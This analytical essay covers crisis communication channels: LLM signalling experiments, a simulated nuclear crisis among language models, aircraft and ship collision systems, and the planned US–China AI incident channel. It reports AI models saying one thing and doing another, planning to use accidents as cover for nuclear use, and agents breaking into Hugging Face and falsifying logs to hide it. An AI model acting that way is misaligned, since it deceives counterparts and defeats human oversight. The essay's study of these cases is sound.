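Researchers have begun to run similar games with language models, which can play thousands of times at little cost. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four fairly small models from the Qwen, Falcon, Granite and Gemma families. In each match, two agents played ten rounds of one of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In half of the 19,200 matches, the agents exchanged one sentence each before every round.

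The main measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Agents changed actions 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. Messages also increased the rate of cooperation by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game, and raised average payoffs.

The large average reduction in switching comes mostly from two small models, Qwen and Granite, which behaved oddly without messages. Qwen agents switched 94 percent of the time and Granite agents 92 percent, whereas agents flipping coins would have switched half the time. Most of them alternated between the two options in every round, even in a game where one option was always better. Messages largely stopped this. Gemma and Falcon agents switched much less to begin with, and messages reduced their switching by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points.

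Steady behaviour is useful in a crisis, since a rival who changes course at random is hard to avoid. But an agent can be steady without being honest. If it promised to cooperate in every round and always defected, it would get a perfect score on this measure because it would never switch.

Lorè and colleagues also varied the wording of messages and the partner's previous move separately. The effect of a friendly or selfish message on an agent's steadiness depended on what its partner had just done. The models apparently consider the sender's past behavior when they interpret a message, but this is far from showing that they correctly discount a liar's messages.

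Deconfliction lines restrict what officers discuss. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) tested how one kind of restriction affects AI agents, in 26,880 games played by GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large. Some pairs of agents wrote freely in English. Others could send only ten numbers of up to three digits, with no agreed meaning. For comparison, some received random numbers that the researchers had inserted, and others had no messages. The researchers instructed each agent to be either cooperative or selfish.

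All four models favoured a small set of numbers, often figures from the payoff table, and receivers' choices varied with the numbers they received. Random numbers had no such effect in single-round games. However, the messages did not reliably improve cooperation. The size and direction of their effect differed between models, and structured messages tended to reduce cooperation when at least one agent was told to be selfish.

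This is weak evidence against narrow crisis channels because the experiment limited which symbols the agents could use, but not what they could communicate about. The US and Soviet navies also used a limited set of signals, but they had agreed beforehand what each one meant, whereas Buscemi and colleagues deliberately left the agents to invent a meaning. People did find the number messages hard to interpret, though, so there is a risk that even a channel with a tiny vocabulary could carry information that human supervisors can't read.

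Some research measures how much agents write rather than whether they mean it. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that agents wrote longer messages in repeated games than in single ones. Message length, like the number of calls on a deconfliction line, shows that parties use a channel, not that they believe the messages. According to *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), how language models use communication to pursue their own goals over long periods is "largely unstudied".

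### Signals and actions in a simulated nuclear crisis

Early crisis simulations with language models, such as one by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, mainly tested whether the models would escalate, and several did. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) also compared what models announced with what they did. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns.

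On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an action and then privately chose one, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but did not show the models the scores.

| Model | Action matched announcement | Action went further | Action was milder | Opponents rated its recent signals highly credible |
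|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 21% |

Opponents discounted announcements from Gemini, the least reliable sender. The simulation helped them by showing each model its opponent's announcements and actions over the last five turns, with the mismatches marked, and by keeping a record of major deceptions for longer.

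The match rates are based on a looser test for mild actions than for nuclear ones. Payne counted an action as a match if it scored within 50 points of the announcement, and the milder actions have scores close together. A model that announced limited sanctions (20) and then ordered artillery fire and air strikes (60) would count as a match. Most neighbouring nuclear options are at least 100 points apart, so going one step further than announced usually counts as a deception.

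Payne found that Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time below 200 points, but only 27 percent of the time between 200 and 500, where it went further than announced in 70 percent of cases. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust at low stakes and exploiting it at high ones. A sender that did this would be dangerous on a crisis channel, because its record on small matters would mislead the other side about large ones.

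However, the spacing of the scores must account for part of the contrast. Payne also seems to have grouped the turns by the action taken, and turns that end in drastic action will include many in which the model exceeded its announcement. Neither problem explains the largest gaps. In one game, Claude announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (a score of 175), then threatened to destroy its opponent's cities (850).

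The signals in this simulation also couldn't work like calls on a crisis channel. Both sides acted at the same time, and each saw the other's announcement only on the next turn, when it could already see the action. An announcement could affect the sender's reputation but couldn't warn the other side. Because honesty didn't put the sender at a disadvantage on that turn, the match rates don't show how truthful the models would be if the truth gave away an advantage.

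The incentives were also nearly the opposite of those on a deconfliction line. The side that escalated more took territory from the other, and a large enough lead won the game. Some briefings warned the leaders that backing down would bring further challenges or the loss of allies. The rules gave the models little reason to concede, though Payne finds it somewhat alarming that none ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

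Still, the games show how models treated opponents whose actions had not matched their announcements. In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 had mostly shown restraint. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat but took only conventional action. Its opponent, Gemini, noted "a consistent pattern of 'say-do' gaps" and predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of nuclear strikes and chose that action, which a simulated accident then turned into all-out nuclear war.

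Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for not following through. Its last announcement was true, but Gemini could not tell in time. Gemini erred by relying on its opponent's past behaviour when the incentives had changed. The game was almost over, so GPT-5.2 had little reason to protect its credibility, like a government that expects war to end the channel anyway.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. The deadlines probably mattered, but the scenarios that had them also described different threats, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects.

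A model could also judge its opponent honest about one subject and dishonest about another. In one game, Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve over a territory "appears genuine, even if their tactical signals are dishonest". Agents on a narrow channel would need to do the opposite: believe a rival's routine messages while doubting its larger claims.

The simulation also included accidents. An action at the nuclear levels had a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning out more drastic than the model had chosen, and only that model was told it was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of games. The model could explain the accident in a public statement but, like the government whose missile went astray, had no evidence to support its explanation.

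In several passages that Payne quotes, models planned to exploit an accident instead of explaining it. Gemini thought its opponent would now consider it more reckless than it was, and intended to use that impression to secure its gains. Claude thought an accident might provide "cover" for deliberately deploying nuclear weapons. If models often reason this way, their rivals have good reason to doubt later claims of an accident.

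High credibility did not guarantee restraint either, as a believable message can still be alarming. When Claude played against itself, both sides were highly credible, but they used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished the game by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 were also highly credible to each other, but they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. Each pairing played only one game, so these results may not be typical.

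### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compares agents with and without a separate narrow channel after they have learned to distrust each other in general. To test this, researchers could first have pairs of agents bargain in a game that rewards lying, until each rated the other's messages as unreliable. The agents would then choose routes in a game where a collision hurts both. Researchers would randomly assign each pair to announce its routes over the old bargaining channel, over a new channel that accepts only routes and times, or not at all. They would compare how often the agents collided and how often the agents acted on an announcement before they could check it.

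If receivers consider only incentives, the old and new channels should work about equally well, because a false route endangers the liar on both. If they treat a lie as evidence of general dishonesty, neither channel should help much. If the new channel works better, that would suggest that separation itself has an effect, perhaps because participants don't carry over habits they learned while bargaining. But the new channel would be both separate and restricted, so the researchers would need a fourth group with a separate but unrestricted channel to tell which property mattered.

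The test would not have to be very large. If a separate channel reduced collisions from 20 percent to 10 percent, about 200 pairs in each of the four groups would give roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The total of about 800 pairs is a small fraction of the number in the study by Lorè and colleagues.

The researchers could run the same test with people, though it would cost more. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) compared announcements with knowledge of a partner's past behaviour as ways for strangers to reach good outcomes. A test of crisis channels would also need to give players evidence that a partner had lied about something else.

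### What small stakes and fictional crises cannot show

In the version of Charness's game with the three orders of events, a player who believed a false promise got 10 pesetas instead of 90, a loss of about 50 cents, whereas a government that believes a false message may lose an air force. With so much at stake, people might be much more suspicious, or they might take more care to make the channel work. We can't tell from experiments with small payments which effect would be stronger.

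Laboratory experiments also remove much of the uncertainty that makes a crisis difficult. Charness's players knew each other's payoffs, so a receiver could calculate what the sender would gain by lying. In a real crisis the receiver often can't do this, and when a rival's officer phones in a flight plan, the main doubt may be whether the rival wants to avoid a clash at all. Experiments that state the payoffs therefore measure how well people use a channel when they already know whether the other side wants to avoid a clash.

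These games also leave out most of what can happen to the channel itself. Politicians can cut a real hotline over an unrelated dispute, and the person who receives a message may have to wait for permission to answer. Neither happened in Charness's experiment with students. Such experiments can test whether a message is believable, but not whether the channel would still be open when someone needed it.

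A further problem with simulations that use AI agents is that a model loses nothing when its simulated country is destroyed. It may also be reproducing the kind of nuclear crisis story it encountered in training. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same Cold War background, so the historical setting alone did not determine their choices. That is a fair answer to the claim that they were simply repeating history, but it doesn't show that any of them would act the same way if its choices moved real aircraft.

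Results about AI agents may also go out of date sooner than results about people. The students in Barcelona probably reasoned about promises much as students do now. But a company can replace a model within months, and Payne notes that newer versions of the models he tested may behave differently. Even without a version change, GPT-5.2 was restrained in one set of scenarios and extremely aggressive in another, so its behavior in the first would have been a poor predictor of its behavior in the second.

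## Automatic safety channels on aircraft and ships

Airliners have sent each other automatic collision warnings since 1990. Their computers exchange messages through the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), and the pilots hear only the resulting spoken instruction, such as "climb, climb". Work on such a system became more urgent in 1956, when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. By the early 1970s, manufacturers had prototypes that worked in staged tests. However, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, they would have raised so many needless alarms near busy airports that crews would have stopped believing them. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, adds that those designs protected an aircraft only from others with the same equipment. TCAS largely avoids this limitation by using transponders,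 the radios that aircraft already used to reply to air traffic control's radar.

### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Each modern transponder broadcasts its aircraft's unique address once a second. A TCAS computer that receives the broadcast sends an interrogation to that address. The reply gives the other aircraft's altitude, and the computer works out that aircraft's distance and direction. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left before the two aircraft are closest. For example, airliners 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds.

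When the time left falls below a threshold, the crew hear "traffic, traffic" and look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction about how fast to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry the system, the computers coordinate their advisories as follows:

1. The first computer to identify a threat chooses up or down from the positions and movements of the two aircraft. Suppose it chooses up.
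2. It sends the other aircraft a message that restricts it to downward advisories, and repeats the message every second while its own advisory lasts.
3. The second computer looks for such a message before choosing. Having received one, it chooses down and sends back the matching restriction.
4. Each pilot switches off the autopilot and starts the manoeuvre within five seconds, normally climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute.

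Occasionally both computers identify a threat at the same moment and choose the same direction. The aircraft with the higher address then reverses its choice. This rule is arbitrary, but it settles who gives way, which the two captains in Farrell's game could not do.

TCAS also limits how much one aircraft must rely on another's reported position. Some newer units track distant traffic using the positions that other aircraft broadcast, but they check those positions by interrogating each aircraft once a minute. They check every 10 seconds once an aircraft is close in either height or distance, and interrogate it every second once it is close in both. All advisories are therefore based on direct interrogation, although the altitude still comes from the other aircraft's equipment, and a wrong altitude can produce a wrong instruction.

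The FAA's safety studies concluded that TCAS would cut critical near-collisions by more than 90 percent, even after counting the few the system itself would cause. That estimate depends on pilots responding as the designers expected.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had TCAS. The controller responsible for them, in Zurich, was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested. Technicians had put his radar into a reduced mode that didn't show visual conflict warnings, and had switched off the main telephone system. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through to him.

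The times below come from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "climb, climb", as the crew start to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend", and the crew comply |
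| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats his instruction, and the crew acknowledge it | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent", and the crew comply |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew report a "TCAS descent" to the controller |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb", but the crew keep descending | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the captain answered that the controller was "guiding us down". The controller then told the crew to look for the other aircraft on their right, when it was on their left. Believing he had solved the problem, he turned his attention to another aircraft, and he missed the Boeing's report because that aircraft called him at the same moment.

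The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS instructions would presumably also have worked if both crews had followed them. Either channel was adequate alone, but together they led both aircraft to descend. The Tupolev's crew could have foreseen this, since a "climb" from TCAS meant that the other aircraft had very likely received a "descend". The controller had no such information, because TCAS did not report its instructions to him.

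The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instructions, and their faster descent after 21:35:10 reduced the difference in height between the aircraft. The version of TCAS on board could reverse its instructions if a crew did the opposite of what they were instructed to do. But a reversal required, among other conditions, that the aircraft had already moved more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and two aircraft descending close together did not meet the conditions. The designers had made reversals difficult so that crews would not lose confidence in a system that kept changing its instructions.

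### Which instruction comes first

The Tupolev's crew had grounds for disobeying TCAS, because their manual described correct execution of the controller's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing's operator based its training on American guidance, which clearly put TCAS first. Documents from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets world standards, left pilots free to use their best judgement and did not cover a conflict between TCAS and a controller, so two crews could each follow their training and still collide.

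Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller tells them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. It argued that TCAS gives an instruction only when the controller has already failed to keep the aircraft separated, and that too little time may remain to discuss it. The BFU thought that pilots should in principle make the final decision, but that they have no better information than TCAS for making it. ICAO now agrees that TCAS takes priority, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a page on a pilot-training site.

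The FAA's guidance gives the same order of precedence and tells controllers not to contradict an advisory once a crew has reported it. The FAA lets a crew decline to respond if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it, but tells them never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The distinction makes sense because an aircraft that flies level still leaves the other room to escape, whereas one that descends when told to climb follows the other down.

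Correcting the software took much longer. In 2004, engineers proposed a change for cases where one aircraft does not follow its instruction (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018). The standard for the revised version, 7.1, followed in 2008, but European regulators made it compulsory for larger aircraft only from December 2015. Version 7.1 also replaced "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster. The designers needed years of records to discover this misunderstanding, even though the messages were so short.

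### False aircraft and false alarms

CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency, describes two weaknesses in version 7.1 and earlier. An attacker with suitable radio equipment can make nonexistent aircraft appear on a cockpit display, and may be able to trigger resolution advisories, the instructions pilots receive to avoid a collision. CISA knew of no remedy for this. An attacker can also impersonate a ground station and switch resolution advisories off. A newer transponder or a move to ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, fixes this second weakness.

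Researchers demonstrated both attacks on certified equipment of the kind airliners carry, according to the University of Genoa's *Serious vulnerabilities discovered in the anti-collision system of airliners*. CISA had received no reports of attacks outside a laboratory and considered them unlikely because they need very specific conditions.

The second attack seems to use a function that lets a ground station change the sensitivity of an aircraft's TCAS. The FAA's booklet, written more than a decade earlier, describes this function as part of the design but not in use in American airspace. Pilots, controllers and the FAA had never agreed on using it. An attacker may therefore be able to exploit a function that brought American crews no benefit.

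False alarms have already occurred without any attack. In the first week of March 2025, crews near Washington's Reagan National Airport received ten false resolution advisories, and three aircraft broke off their landings. House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) wrote that the FAA had traced the signals to a Secret Service system for countering drones. The Secret Service had allegedly run it outside the agreed limits and without telling the FAA. According to Fortune (2025), Senator Ted Cruz said that the equipment used a frequency similar to TCAS's and that the FAA had warned against the tests.

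The cause of the false alerts is not entirely settled. Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that the Secret Service denied testing counter-drone equipment on 1 March, the date Cruz gave. But Shepardson's *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* (2025) reports that the FAA also blamed counter-drone testing.

Crews should probably obey an advisory even if they suspect it is false. Following one usually takes an aircraft no more than 300 to 500 feet from its assigned height. If ignoring a real advisory does 1,000 times as much harm as obeying a false one, obeying is better whenever the chance of a real threat is above about 1 in 1,000. The low risk of obeying is a large part of why pilots can give an automatic message precedence over their own judgement. It would not justify giving the same precedence to a warning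 of attack. The government that saw a missile land near its base had no such low-risk precaution, since its response could itself start a war. Frequent false advisories still do harm, though, because crews may start to hesitate.

### Why ships hide

Ships have a system with a similar purpose, the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A large ship under way broadcasts its identity, position, course and speed every few seconds, and nearby ships display them. The position normally comes from the ship's own satellite navigation receiver. Unlike TCAS, AIS does not interrogate the other vessel to measure its distance, and nothing in the broadcast proves that it is true. An officer on a nearby ship can check it against radar, but someone reading the track in an office hundreds of miles away cannot.

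Receivers on shore and on satellites collect AIS broadcasts, and governments, banks and insurers now use them to look for ships that load sanctioned oil or fish illegally. An owner whose ship broadcasts its true position can therefore lose the cargo, the insurance or the ship. In May 2020 the US government warned the shipping industry that switching off or manipulating AIS was a common way to conceal sanctioned trade. The practice has since become common in the "shadow fleet", the mostly old tankers that carry Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil. Some switch off their transmitters near a port or when they meet another tanker, some broadcast a false position, and some use another ship's identity.

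Deliberate misuse of AIS is difficult to measure. A gap in a ship's track may be an attempt to deceive, but it may also result from poor reception, a broken transmitter or a captain switching AIS off to hide from pirates, which the rules allow. Interference with satellite navigation can make an honest crew's ship broadcast a position many miles from where it is, and crews that falsify their positions can use such interference as an excuse.

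A shipowner can profit from turning off a ship's AIS transmitter even if doing so makes a collision much more likely. Suppose he earns an extra $2 million by hiding one port call, and hiding it raises the chance of a collision on that voyage from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If a collision would cost him $200 million, the added risk costs him about $18,000 on average. He would still gain if the added risk were a hundred times greater. Part of the danger also falls on other ships, whose crews may not expect to meet his. His ship's AIS receiver still works when its transmitter is off, so his crew can use other captains' honest reports to avoid them.

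An airline has no comparable reason to falsify an altitude during an encounter, because the lie would endanger its own aircraft within seconds. In the earlier inequality on when honesty is worthwhile, enforcement raised the gain from lying on AIS, while the gain on TCAS stayed close to zero. Both systems carry coordination messages, and most ships have nothing to hide, so they still have good reason to send accurate ones.

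Stricter enforcement could make the AIS messages that ships still send less safe to rely on. If inspectors treat every gap as suspicious, an owner with something to hide has a reason to broadcast a false position instead of going silent. A false position is harder for an inspector to notice than a gap, and may be worse for a nearby crew, because it misleads them. Keeping AIS data away from enforcers would remove the incentive, but it would also help smugglers and illegal fishing fleets. Governments may reasonably prefer to catch them, even if this makes the safety system less reliable.

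AIS is also closer than TCAS to a channel between rivals, because some of its users try to deceive others. Airlines compete for passengers but never gain from a mid-air collision, and regulators make them carry compatible equipment and train crews to obey it. TCAS therefore shows that machines can coordinate within seconds under fixed rules, but not that they could do so between enemies. It can't protect other aircraft from a fighter pilot who switches off his transponder to stay hidden.

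## The US–China channel for AI incidents

After trade talks in New York on 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that might threaten national security. Unlike TCAS, this channel would have people at both ends, and they would work for rival states. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) places the proposal amid fierce competition and accusations of AI theft. In a brief first response, China's state news agency said the two sides had discussed AI, but Beijing's view of the proposal remained unclear, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Within a week, both governments announced that they would set up a channel.

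### Two versions of one agreement

The White House published its account on 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
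| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their establishment |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". President Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry did not confirm that Xi had agreed. It said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but continued to write "AI".

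The two governments use different names for the same talks, which need not cause trouble. Moscow and Washington each wrote in their own language on the 1963 hotline. But a duty officer has to know which events to report, and in ordinary English a "super intelligence incident" would involve only a very advanced system. The White House evidently uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same thing, but a written definition would remove the doubt.

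Each government devoted only one sentence to the channel. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) points out that the channel is a separate provision from the dialogue and has no starting date. The dialogue could therefore continue for years without the channel opening.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent spoke about the channel at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026), he said the two governments were building direct channels so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident. Phoenix TV (2026) instead reported that he hoped to build a notification channel with China. He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

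Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026). Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the Global Times (2026) account mentions no progress on the incident channel. Global Times separately reported that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan on "strategic stability".

Bessent later told CNBC they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping such a promise, so for now it is more a reassurance than a rule.

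The officials were due to meet after the summit. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported that the two governments had confirmed the meeting for 27 November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### When the intruder is an AI agent

Agents built on OpenAI's models had already carried out two intrusions. In one, nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters, as cited by VOA.

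Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

A Chinese ministry that found the same agents on its network would have much more reason to suspect an attack than Australia, which is an American ally. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November that if agents got into sensitive infrastructure in the United States or China, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. He thought a hotline could be "a step in the right direction".

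The missile problem from the earlier discussion of theory also arises here, but with worse evidence. An accidental intrusion and a deliberate one can leave the same traces, and agents that falsify logs make an accident look planned. The government on the other end may not know the truth either. If the developer has not yet recognised the agents as its own, an American official could sincerely but wrongly deny that any American system was involved.

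A warning is far more persuasive if it arrives before the victim has noticed the intrusion. Suppose American agents enter Chinese networks 100 times, and 30 of the intrusions are attacks and 70 are accidents. Washington warns Beijing of half the accidents before Beijing discovers them, but of only 2 percent of the attacks, because a warning would expose the operation. On average, Beijing then receives early warnings of 35 accidents and 0.6 attacks, so an intrusion that comes with an early warning has only about a 1.7 percent chance of being an attack.

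But the chance for the other intrusions rises from 30 percent to about 46 percent. A working channel makes silence more suspicious, and a company that is slow to recognise its own agents could make an innocent government look guilty. Attackers could also adapt, for example by reporting one intrusion as an accident to distract from another.

### What the governments have not settled

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked in comments published by The Straits Times whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Paul Triolo, who specialises in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings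 Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Triolo's trigger would cover intrusions like those at Hugging Face and the Australian portal, while Chan's might cover neither. A low threshold would give the staff regular practice, as the daily calls over Syria did, but each government would have to admit many embarrassing failures to its main competitor. With a high threshold, the line might go unused for years, and the staff might have no experience with real messages when the first one arrived.

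Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divides possible incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI. Accidents suit a crisis channel better because no government will give notice of its own attack. It might, however, report an attack by criminals using a model made in its country. Model theft is a poor subject for the channel because the thief gains from it and both sides would use the calls to trade accusations. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recommended that the two governments first establish a way to define urgent safety concerns.

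It is also unclear who would answer. Triolo thinks the line would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Sisson says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. Both are probably right. Engineers can compare logs, but they can't say whether their government ordered an intrusion, and Chinese engineers may need political approval to reply at all. So the technicians would need a way to quickly reach someone with authority, and the governments have not described one.

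Before a government can warn anyone about an incident at a private company, it has to find out what happened. Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to tell each other. A company may delay reporting because a report would expose it to lawsuits, or because it does not yet understand what its agents did. Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin (2026) that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. If those requirements included keeping logs that agents can't alter, both governments would have more reliable evidence than a company's own account.

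The governments have published no deadline for a reply. A proposal in Lawfare describes a scenario in which China learns that an advanced AI in a third country is accumulating resources on the stock markets and trying to reach systems linked to critical infrastructure. The two countries might then have only minutes to act. The existing defence telephone link would be far too slow, because it allows 24 hours to accept or decline a call. But a full explanation within minutes will often be impossible, especially if AI agents have falsified their logs. A more realistic rule would require an immediate acknowledgement and a fuller answer later.

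The question of evidence is probably the hardest, and InfoCom leaves open what each side would share. A useful warning might give the agents' network addresses, the accounts they had taken over and when the developer shut them down. The receiving side could check these details against its own records and use them to remove the agents, even if it did not believe the incident was an accident. This part of the message is coordination, and acting on it takes little trust, just as the coalition needed little trust to stop bombing near Deir ez-Zor.

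Sharing these details would put the sender at risk, because they could reveal how a company tests its models or show a rival which software weaknesses the company's agents had found. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If incident reports later appeared in a trade complaint, senders would quickly start including much less detail.

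### Protecting the line from the chip dispute

Bessent and He Lifeng lead both the AI dialogue and the trade talks, and United Daily News reports that officials are preparing the AI dialogue as part of the trade negotiations. This gives the channel powerful sponsors but puts it close to trade bargaining, and a crisis channel needs protection from such bargaining. Either government could suspend the AI talks to punish the other over tariffs, as China did with military talks in 2022 because of a dispute over Taiwan.

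American officials have tried to keep at least one dispute out of the talks on the AI mechanism. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said in September that the talks did not include export controls on advanced AI chips, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. The leaders still met three days later, but they had several other reasons to want the summit. The two governments would have fewer reasons to keep a technical line open when relations are bad.

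Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He said China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But a crisis channel requires much less than a treaty, and neither country would have to slow its work on AI to report an accident.

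Chinese opinion is divided too. In July, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and they expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway, according to Asia Times (2026). Academics have been more hopeful. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in May called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, 2026).

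In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren propose a standing forum for AI risks and incidents, informed by the 1998 maritime agreement between the two militaries. They argue that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The maritime precedent is less encouraging than they suggest, because meetings have been cancelled and the dispute over American patrols remains unresolved. The two governments may find it easier to agree that stray AI agents should be kept out of hospital computers than to agree about patrols.

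The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, also favours regular contact. The full title of its paper *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Regular talks would help in a way that a telephone number would not, because staff who have discussed minor incidents are more likely to understand the first serious message.

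### The four tests

Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is operating, so nobody can yet apply any of the four tests to it. The test of use will become possible first, if officials disclose some of the traffic. Meetings of the dialogue don't count as use, because they show only that officials are willing to discuss AI.

It will be harder to tell whether the receivers believe the warnings, because the best evidence would be in internal Chinese and American papers. An exercise could answer part of the question sooner. One government could release harmless agents into a test network built by the other, send a warning, and see whether the receiving technicians could match it to their own records. A match would show that the technicians could check a warning, but not that their leaders would accept it during a dispute over Taiwan.

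To test for a change in behaviour, researchers would need a real incident in which a government received a warning and then refrained from a counterattack or a public accusation. Even then, they would struggle to show that the warning had prevented a clash, because the two countries have no long record of AI incidents to compare it with and both governments would have reasons to keep the details secret.

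The November meeting may provide more modest evidence first. The experts who spoke to VOA would consider it a success if the two sides exchanged information about recent incidents and safety practices. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called this conversation about risks "the low-hanging fruit". If American officials shared something about the Hugging Face intrusion that OpenAI had not already published, the Chinese officials would have some idea of how much information a real warning might contain.

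## What a crisis channel between AI systems would need

Nobody appears to have built a crisis channel with AI agents at both ends or published a complete design for one, though military analysts and researchers who study commercial AI agents have proposed many of the parts. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing are planning and the AI hotline suggested in Lawfare would both connect human officials.

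### From drones to company agents

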